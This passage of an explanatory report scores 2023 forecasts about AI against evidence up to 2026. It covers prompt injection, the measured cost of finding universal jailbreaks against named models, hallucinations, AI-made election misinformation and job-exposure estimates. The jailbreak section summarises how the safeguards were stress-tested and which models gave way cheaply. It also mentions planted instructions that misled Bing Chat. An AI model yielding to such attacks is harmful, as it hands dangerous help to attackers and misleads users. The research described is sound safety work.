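All the successful attacks described so far were demonstrations with no real victims. They show that an attacker could steal an Atlas user's documents, but not that this has happened to many people. Underhill's report shows criminals preparing to attack, which is closer to harm, but it does not measure losses.

In December 2025, David C wrote that if developers build models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow like the one that SQL injection caused. Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. If prompt injection follows a similar schedule, a warning from April 2023 would still have years to come true.

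The verdict on Tramèr's "disaster" is **still open**. He gave no date or threshold. A fair test would be whether investigators trace serious losses among many users to planted instructions. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in March 2023 that attackers might use hijacked assistants to steal data and spread worms, and the verdict on that warning is also still open. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a message that spreads like a worm, but only in a mock email application.

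The lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that people are safe. Someone whose assistant leaks a file may never learn that it did, or may blame a stolen password. Precautions may also have prevented some harm. OpenAI added a mode in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites. It also advises users to check the agent's requests for confirmation carefully. Willison proposed such requests in 2023.

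### What it costs to break a safeguard

Jailbreaks are easier to measure than prompt injection because a tester can send thousands of harmful requests and count the useful answers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, did this in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports how leading models responded to 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks.

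The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, that could be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester had put together. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each field. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%) of those 72 requests.

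| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost estimates assume that an attacker tries combinations at random, needing about 16 attempts to find one that works on Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill made a large difference on Grok, where 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For computer attacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24.

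The zeros are impressive but do not show that the two stronger models are secure. If about 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, or 300,000, a random sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them. The expert's failure to find any makes a number that high less plausible, but the test cannot rule out a smaller number.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. Their automated graders rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. The graders scored whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether its instructions would work. The dollar figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The researchers tested models only in conversation, without tools,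 so the results provide no evidence about prompt injection.

None of these limits is likely to reverse the ranking, because the same attacks, under nearly the same conditions, worked hundreds of times on two models and never on the others. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, in which separate programs screen the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its answers. Anthropic introduced such a system in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

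Newer models are not necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other field. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment and little to more capable models. Companies have protected the subjects that worry them most. The speaker's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get the same model to help with other kinds of harm.

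Models that anyone can download have fared worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that unskilled attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. A published jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that another leading Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when a jailbreak was used. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, but anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without them.

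### Whether "unsolved" is still the right word

In 2023 MIT Technology Review described jailbreaking as a battle without end, in which a new trick appeared for every fix. That is still broadly true, but the tricks now work better on some models than on others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to succeed. In its November 2026 results, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries on the Google model and about 50 on OpenAI's.

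Both companies have therefore reached or come close to the 95% that Willison thought too low. His argument still applies, because some attacks succeed and an attacker can try again. But 50 tries take longer than 12 and give the company more chances to notice. A $14,000 cost might also stop a lone teenager, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

A high price protects the public less than it seems to, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. In July 2026, the relevant price was therefore often Grok's $58, not Claude's $14,000. A universal jailbreak also works on many requests, and its finder can share it. With prompt injection, the attacker can spread the cost over many victims. An attack that cost $14,000 to develop and worked on 10,000 people would cost $1.40 per victim.

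"Unsolved" is therefore still accurate if a solution has to work however much an attacker spends, as the fix for SQL injection does. But the word applies equally to a model that can be broken for $58 and one that withstands $14,000 worth of attacks, and that difference now matters more than whether a perfect defence exists. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a finer measure, grading jailbreaks much as security engineers grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a grade based on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. With such grades, forecasters could make predictions that are easier to score than "no known fix", such as that no leading model will have a jailbreak of the worst grade in 2028.

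### Would the false answers stop?

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts the responses. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and received no answer. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still makes mistakes 20% of the time. Marcus thought that error rate far too high for a provider of news or medical information.

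Suleyman's forecast is incomplete as a resolution criterion because it doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on multiple-choice questions in March 2023, three months before the forecast, so its error rate on that test was already below 20%, at 13.6%. But Crovitz, a co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard repeated 80–98% of a sample of known falsehoods in his colleagues' tests that year. NewsGuard chose claims that were likely to cause trouble, while the multiple-choice questions came from ordinary academic subjects.

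Whether a model passes Suleyman's test can also depend on how the scorer counts errors. If each factual statement a model makes has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten statements has a 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, chance of containing at least one error. With 12 statements the chance is 22%, so the same model would pass the test with short answers and fail it with slightly longer ones. The treatment of unanswered questions matters too. If a model answers 40 questions out of 100, declines the rest and gets 10 of those answers wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions but 25% of the questions it answered.

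A bet would also have to specify whether the model may search the web. Searching gives it current facts, but it can still choose an unreliable source or misread what it finds. Greshake and colleagues cite early research on search chatbots in which the answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. Search also exposes the model to prompt injection. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, planted instructions led Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

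Suleyman's forecast **cannot be scored**, because his wording lets a grader choose questions and a way of counting that put the same model on either side of 20%. This verdict therefore doesn't rely on measured error rates from 2025 and 2026. The deadline is also as vague as Cotra's "by 2025". If Suleyman had taken Marcus's bet, the forecast would have had a clear result, because the two would have had to agree on the questions, the counting rule, the use of search and a date.

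Sam Altman made a similar prediction that June at a university in Delhi. He expected the hallucination problem to be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, or by about June 2025 (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*). Altman gave a clearer date than Suleyman but no threshold, so his forecast cannot be scored either.

O'Brien also quotes the best-known prediction on the other side, made in August 2023 by Emily Bender, the linguist and co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper: "This isn't fixable." She argued that language models only select plausible next words, and that when the result is true, "that is by chance". If she meant chance in the statistical sense, she was wrong even then, because GPT-4 scored 86.4% on multiple-choice questions with four options each, where guessing would have scored about 25%. A fairer reading is that nothing in the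 process checks a statement against the facts, which was true of ChatGPT's original training.

The fairer reading supports only the conclusion that a language model working alone cannot guarantee the truth of what it writes. That does not mean errors must stay common enough to matter. Developers can also add search engines or programs that check calculations, and Bender's claim leaves unclear whether a product with such additions would count as a fix. She was speaking of a mismatch between language models and the uses that companies proposed for them. A reliable product that depended on outside checks would refute her claim on a loose reading, but not on a strict reading that considers only the models themselves.

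The verdict on "This isn't fixable" is **still open**. A solution would prove Bender wrong, and however long the problem lasts, someone could still solve it later. She also made a prediction that is easier to test: even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. A researcher could check this by comparing a model's error rates on familiar and obscure subjects and recording how many of the errors readers catch. If she is right, a more accurate chatbot could still mislead people badly, because they would check its answers less often and the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

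## A flood of misinformation

In early 2023, many people worried more about liars using chatbot technology than about chatbots' own mistakes. They predicted that cheap fake articles, pictures and voices would overwhelm the public and distort elections. For that to happen, someone has to make a lot of false material (supply), many people have to see it (reach), and it has to change what they believe or do (effect).

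The three links multiply. If propagandists publish n items, each item gets v views on average, and each view changes a mind with probability e, they change about n × v × e minds. A language model makes it cheaper to increase n. But people have only so many hours to read and watch, so ten times as many posts may get a tenth of the views each. Much of the argument in 2023 was about whether v would fall as n grew.

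### What each side predicted

The most careful warning came in January 2023 from Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience. The researchers, from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford, drew on a workshop of 30 specialists they had held in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists and make campaigns larger. They also thought foreign operators would write more like locals and would less often give themselves away by reusing text. They hedged most of this with "may", but they were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations. They noted that a propagandist also needs a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it.

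NewsGuard, the company that rates news sources, tested ChatGPT the same month. For *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories from the company's catalogue, often in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist. It did so for 80 of them, though some took as many as five tries. "Superspreader" was a forecast about reach, but the test measured only whether ChatGPT would write falsehoods on request.

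Gary Marcus made the boldest claims. Just after ChatGPT's release, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". On 5 April 2023, in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he predicted that the 2024 election would be "a train wreck". He expected propagandists to publish endless variations of fake stories that nobody could tell from real ones, and feared that people would end up believing nothing. Geoffrey Hinton described a similar outcome in May, saying that the average person would not "know what is true anymore", but he gave no date.

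Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already disagreed in March, after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with researchers. Many experts expected a wave of abuse. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that writing lies was not the hard part of propaganda, a point they repeated in their reply to the pause letter. They proposed that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use followed the leak within a few months. In June, they went further in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, writing that the bottleneck "has always been" distribution and that AI lowered bad actors' costs but gave them no new capabilities.

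In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) focused on demand for misinformation. They published in October, six months after Marcus's interview, so they had more evidence to draw on. They argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone read. Most people saw little of it because they got their news from a few familiar outlets. The heavy consumers were a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions, who sought it out and could already find plenty.

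They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more views. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If false stories make up 5% of the news people consume and reliable news gains 1% in audience, false stories have to gain 19% to add as many views. If they make up 1%, they have to gain 99%. But the calculation treats every view as equally important, and a false story that persuades a few people to commit violence may matter more than its share of views suggests.

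### The supply of fake material

NewsGuard's counts of AI-written news sites give the longest series. In April 2023 its analysts found 49 sites, in seven languages, that appeared to be written mostly or entirely by AI, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By March 2026 the count had grown about sixtyfold, to 3,006 sites in 16 languages, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

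NewsGuard lists a site if AI clearly produces a substantial part of its content, there is strong evidence that nobody properly supervises the output, an average reader could mistake the site for ordinary journalism, and it does not disclose its use of AI. The articles do not have to be false. Many of the sites exist to earn money from automated advertising, and accurate articles can earn it too. NewsGuard finds that the sites often originate false claims, but its total includes every site that meets the criteria, whether or not it has published any.

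Better detection also accounts for an unknown part of the growth. In 2023 the analysts searched for stock phrases that chatbots produce. They now use detection software from Pangram Labs and check the results by hand. NewsGuard puts current growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, but even if all 3,006 sites had appeared in the preceding year, the average would have been only 250 a month. Either growth has sped up sharply or the new software is finding sites that the old searches missed.

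Fake material about elections took longer to arrive. WIRED magazine collected 78 examples of AI use worldwide in the 2024 elections, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, has 133. Two years later the numbers were much larger, at least in American advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, identified 220 AI-generated ones in the 2026 campaign, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The 2024 figure was $50,000. The project thinks the 2026 total is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

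Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* that Republican campaigns made the vast majority of these advertisements, usually to show Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Others are harder to classify. In March 2026 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a video that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out his social media posts. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that the footage was fake but that Talarico had written the posts.

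Chatbot makers have not stopped their products from producing misinformation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, that found significant flaws in the chatbots' safeguards as late as October 2026. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves.

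The prediction that AI would greatly increase the supply of fake material **held up**. Goldstein and colleagues' more specific judgement that propagandists would find language models useful also held up, since operators from Russia and Iran have used them. These successes do little to show which side was right, because the doubters had conceded that AI made false material cheaper to produce. Marcus's prediction about elections was one election cycle too early, as the surge in AI-generated American campaign advertising came in 2026.

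### Who saw it

Reach can be measured more cleanly for music than for news because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer (October 2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days these tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that software played the tracks to collect royalties. If 85% of the streams in the latest figures were also fraudulent, people listening to AI tracks would account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

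This is what the doubters would have expected, but two features of the comparison exaggerate the gap. New uploads compete with decades of older music, so most new tracks by human musicians also get few plays. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which accounts for part of their low reach. The figure might be very different on a social network that recommended AI content without labeling it, so the doubters' case depends on platforms continuing to limit the reach of such content.

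Before the 2024 election, the security specialist Bruce Schneier expected, in *Political Disinformation and AI*, that cheaper tools would bring more countries and more domestic operators into propaganda. But he called distribution the hard part, because a propagandist needs a network of fake accounts to post the material and others to boost it, and companies such as Meta had become much better at finding such accounts.

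OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans show how operators have tried to get around this. In October 2026 it described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026). The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, but the operators still had to build an organisation to get the documents noticed.

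The Iranian campaign fits the doubters' argument less well. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the copy "looked and felt and read authentic", and that legitimate outlets published it for that reason. The better writing helped the articles reach those outlets' readers, because editors might have rejected clumsy propaganda. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, where no editors could pass them on to a wider audience, and these attracted little attention.

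Being able to vary text easily may also help propagandists avoid detection. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer who became a critic of the company, told Xinhua that they can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's moderators. Goldstein and colleagues had similarly predicted that varied text would be harder to discover. Their prediction cannot be scored because nobody can count the campaigns that went undetected. Those campaigns also make every other count of influence operations less reliable. OpenAI can see what its own users ask for, but not what someone asks a downloaded model on a private computer.

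American campaigns in 2026 avoided the distribution problem by buying airtime. Spending on the 220 advertisements that the Wesleyan project found averaged about $620,000 each, far more than it costs to generate a video. The money put fabricated scenes in front of many voters, but AI did not make the airtime cheaper. The total of $137 million was still less than 1% of the more than $15 billion spent on the entire 2024 US election cycle.

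Few forecasters in early 2023 gave much weight to the risk that chatbots themselves would spread misinformation. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. A propagandist who got a false story into those answers would not need fake accounts to reach voters. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the falsehoods chatbots absorb and repeat are a greater threat than those people create with them. The Brennan Center's results are more reassuring, because the chatbots it tested consistently pushed back against well-known election conspiracy theories, though obscure or new falsehoods would be a harder test.

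The prediction about reach **partly held up**. By 2026 AI-generated fabrications were reaching large audiences, but nobody has shown that they drowned out real news, as Marcus's "tidal wave" implied they would. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that distribution would remain the bottleneck **held up** better, though the Iranian articles show that fluent writing that is easy to produce can sometimes make distribution easier.

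### The elections of 2024

Marcus's "train wreck" prediction is the only major claim about the effect of misinformation that has a deadline. Read strictly, it means that AI-generated falsehoods would seriously disrupt the election or throw its result into doubt. It could also be read more charitably, to mean only that they would be among the main sources of false belief during the campaign.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 of WIRED's cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies or chatbot errors. In others, campaigns had used AI openly. One candidate in California, who had lost his voice to laryngitis, used a clone of it to talk to voters. The other 39 cases included four financial scams, leaving 35 attempts at political deception in a year of elections around the world.

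The two researchers then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring an actor, for example, or someone skilled in Photoshop. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an educational charity that collected falsehoods about the US election. "Cheap fakes", which are real or staged material that someone has cut, slowed down or relabelled, appeared in its collection seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

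The most famous AI fake of the US campaign was a phone message in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans street magician who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The low price fits the alarmed view of the supply of misinformation, but few people repeated the trick. AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the last weeks before the vote, which were that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal disaster agency was mishandling hurricane relief.

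Marcus's prediction **failed** on both readings, though the evidence has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan were grading a dispute in which they had taken a side, and they had to judge each creator's intentions. Lists compiled from news reports also miss whatever journalists did not notice. This is especially likely with text, the main concern of Goldstein and colleagues, because a fake article shows fewer signs of its origin than a fake video. But a train wreck would have been hard to miss. Even if a great deal of hidden AI text circulated in 2024, Marcus would be right only if it also had a large effect.

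Narayanan and Kapoor's own test from March 2023, whether reports of malicious use would appear at all, should be judged just as strictly. After the 2024 election, they wrote that they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion that anyone attributed to language models, which is a much easier standard for a sceptic to meet. The reports they had originally asked about did eventually appear, and the Iranian and Russian campaigns are clear examples.

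### Can a machine change a voter's mind?

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews research showing that political persuasion was difficult long before language models. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their own nine experiments gave the same result. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or how legitimate people thought the election was.

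These experiments provide a base rate, but an average near zero doesn't prove there is no effect. An advertisement that shifts half a percentage point of an evenly divided electorate could decide a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2/d^2 people in each, where p is the share who support the candidate. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.005, that is about 157,000 people per group, and few experiments are that large. In one that was, Aggarwal and colleagues tested eight months of social media advertising on 2 million persuadable voters. They found effects on turnout, but much smaller ones than commentators often assume.

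Conversation with a language model appears to be more persuasive than a one-way message. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about a vaccine, and made people more favourable to climate action and less prejudiced against undocumented immigrants. Costello and colleagues, who ran the conspiracy experiment, found that their chatbot did not weaken belief in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. This suggests much of the chatbot's persuasiveness came from having facts to support its case. A propagandist's falsehoods might therefore be less persuasive, although a model can also mislead by citing true facts selectively.

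The participants in these experiments were paid to talk to the model. Voters outside a laboratory can close the chat, so the bottleneck is again reaching people. Chen and colleagues, whom Simon and Altay also cite, compared AI persuasion with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people to listen. They concluded that a model can match human persuaders when people have to listen, but that traditional methods are still much easier to use on a large scale.

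Both camps had foreseen this possibility. Goldstein and colleagues listed one-to-one chatbots among the new tactics that might emerge. In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud. By June they were writing that AI brought no new capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier view. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them only in a footnote, calling the idea "entirely speculative". That was a fair description in October 2023, but their confident conclusion therefore did not cover the form of AI persuasion that has since done best in experiments. It is not yet known whether propagandists will manage to use it on large numbers of unpaid, unwilling people.

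### The midterms of November 2026

The 2026 campaign was a harder test for the doubters than 2024, because this time AI-generated material was plentiful and campaigns paid to show it to people. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the AI-generated advertisements did not sway voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Republicans, who made most of the advertisements, lost heavily at every level.

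Those results rule out an overwhelming effect but provide little evidence about a modest one. In a bad year, a party's advertisements can reduce its margin of defeat, or increase it if the fakes annoy people. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, not just count winners and losers. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, summarise a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and conclude that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain.

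The prediction about the effect of AI falsehoods in 2024 **failed**, and the undated prediction that they will one day swing elections is **still open**. Most of the research comes from rich democracies with strong news organisations, and Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in 2023 that they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere.

### A slow loss of trust

Marcus feared that people would stop believing anything, and Hinton feared that they would no longer know what was true. One objection to the election studies is that they would miss this kind of damage. Experiments compare people who saw a fake with people who did not, usually over a few weeks. If a decade of fakes makes everyone a little more suspicious, both groups change together and the comparison does not detect it. Counting deepfakes would not detect it either, since people can doubt a real photograph just because they know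 that fakes exist.

The objection is right about the method, and it also shows that Hinton and Marcus made different predictions, which a single survey could tell apart. Suppose researchers show people a mix of real and fake news reports every year, and in the first year people believe 70% of the real ones and 30% of the fakes. If Hinton is right, the two figures will move towards each other until people are only guessing. If Marcus is right, both will fall, perhaps to 45% and 5%. People would still distinguish real from fake as well as before, with a gap of 40 points, but they would reject more than half of the real reports. A survey that asked only about fakes would miss this and show an improvement, because belief in fakes would have fallen from 30% to 5%.

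There is little direct evidence. In a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, people who had watched a deepfake trusted every kind of media less, even after the researchers told them that the video was fake. That is the mechanism Marcus had in mind, but each participant saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the distrust lasted. There is also limited evidence for the "liar's dividend", in which a politician escapes blame by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated. Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to older ways of denying the truth, because whether people accept a denial depends largely on whether they already trust the politician.

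In March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist University survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. But people can expect others to encounter falsehoods and still trust the news themselves. Their worry may also come as much from warnings about fakes as from the fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier cautioned that exaggerated alarm could itself reduce trust in accurate news, which means that predicting a loss of trust could help cause one.

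Even a clear fall in trust since 2023 would not show that AI-generated material caused it, because political polarisation and the decline of newspapers were already reducing trust. A convincing study would have to show that trust fell faster among people who saw more of this material, after allowing for their politics and earlier habits, and rule out the possibility that distrustful people seek out the places where it circulates. Simon and Altay accept that general scepticism about online material may rise, but expect people to respond by relying more on sources they already trust. By July 2025, they had found little evidence of widespread doubt about all information. A year later, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described AI-generated attack advertisements as "everywhere".

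Marcus's fear that people will believe nothing is therefore **still open**. Hinton's is also open on the strict reading, that people can only guess. On the charitable reading, that fakes fool most people now and then, he was almost certainly right, but he deserves little credit because propagandists could already do that in 2023 by putting a new caption on an old photograph. They still can. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein circulated as a picture of Maduro with a bag over his head.

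## Job losses

In late March 2023, news sites reported that AI could wipe out 300 million jobs. The number came from Goldman Sachs economists, who had estimated how much of people's current work AI might be able to do. This measure, called job exposure, is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the share of jobs that will disappear. Treating exposure as job loss was the most common mistake in the 2023 debate about work. Someone whose tasks are highly exposed may spend the saved time on other work, and a company whose costs fall may sell more and keep all its staff.

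### What the exposure estimates measured

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains the most influential estimate for the United States. Researchers from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania released it in March and revised it in August. They used O*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. People and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. A task was directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could do this, and partly exposed if the model would first need extra software built around it.

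The team then gave each occupation a score of d + 0.5s, where d is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed and s is the share that need extra software. The tasks in s count for half because the software takes further investment. By this score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that need extra software.

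| What counts as exposed | US workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|
| Tasks ChatGPT alone could speed up | 3% |
| The same, plus half weight for tasks that need extra software | 19% |
| The same, plus full weight for tasks that need extra software | 49% |

Eloundou and colleagues said they did not predict how quickly companies would adopt the technology. Their score does not distinguish between tasks that AI takes over and tasks that it helps a person do. Barbers scored as fairly exposed, and the researchers acknowledged that their raters knew a lot about language models but little about many of the jobs. They also acknowledged that people and GPT-4 gave matching ratings only about two-thirds of the time on the main measure.

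Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used the same database for *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, dated 26 March 2023. They judged that AI could do 13 of O*NET's 39 kinds of work activity, up to level 4 on its seven-point scale of difficulty. On that assumption, AI could work out the interest cost of financing a new building (level 4) but could not analyse the cost of medical care across all US hospitals (level 6). They left out jobs that people do mostly outdoors or with their hands.

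They weighted each occupation's activities by importance and complexity, then weighted the occupations by how many people work in them. They concluded that AI could do a quarter of all work in the United States. To extend the estimate to the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect farming in poorer countries. They estimated that AI could do 18% of the world's work, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

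The economists counted exposed jobs in full-time equivalents. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four clerks, they would count one job as exposed, even if the employer kept all four clerks. Their separate estimate of replacement was much lower. They assumed, for illustration, that AI replaces a worker when it can do at least half of the job, in which case it would replace 7% of US workers, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They expected most displaced workers to find new jobs eventually, but noted that since the 1980s technology had removed work faster than it had created it, so the first effect on demand for labour might be negative.

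Press coverage left out much of this. SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) reported a prediction that the jobs "could be eliminated", and Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* reported one that they "could be lost". SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) added a deadline, "over the next decade". Hatzius and colleagues' ten-year period was one of faster productivity growth, starting when about half of businesses had adopted AI. They thought the start would be hard to predict. With the electric motor and the personal computer, faster growth began about 20 years after the invention.

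Neither exposure estimate can be scored as a forecast of job losses, because the researchers did not make one. The estimates are still useful for sorting occupations by exposure, and economists have since used the scores from Eloundou's team to check whether the more exposed occupations have done worse.

### Forecasts with deadlines

The pause letter only asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, but in spring 2023 three organisations made numerical predictions about jobs, with deadlines that have not yet arrived.

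The World Economic Forum asked employers what they expected over the next five years. Fox Business' *WEF survey says world will shed 14 million jobs by 2027* reports that employers expected 83 million jobs to disappear and 69 million to appear, in a dataset of 673 million. The net loss would be 14 million jobs, or 2%. The more alarming claim that almost a quarter of jobs would change comes from adding the losses and gains, which gives 152 million, or 23%.

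According to the forum's summary in CICA's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, new technology was expected to create more jobs than it destroyed, and the biggest threats to jobs were slow growth, shortages and inflation. The forecast net loss of 14 million jobs was therefore not mainly about AI, and a loss of that size would be no evidence that employers had been right about AI. The totals for jobs created and jobs lost are also hard to check, because labour statistics usually count people in work, and the same net loss could come from 200 million jobs disappearing and 186 million appearing. The verdict on the net figure is **open** until the end of 2027.

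In an interview on 1 May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company would suspend or slow hiring in back-office departments such as human resources, which employed roughly 26,000 people (Ford, 2023, *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*). He said he "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years, or 7,800 jobs by May 2028. IBM then told CRN that it had no "blanket hiring 'pause'" (*IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*).

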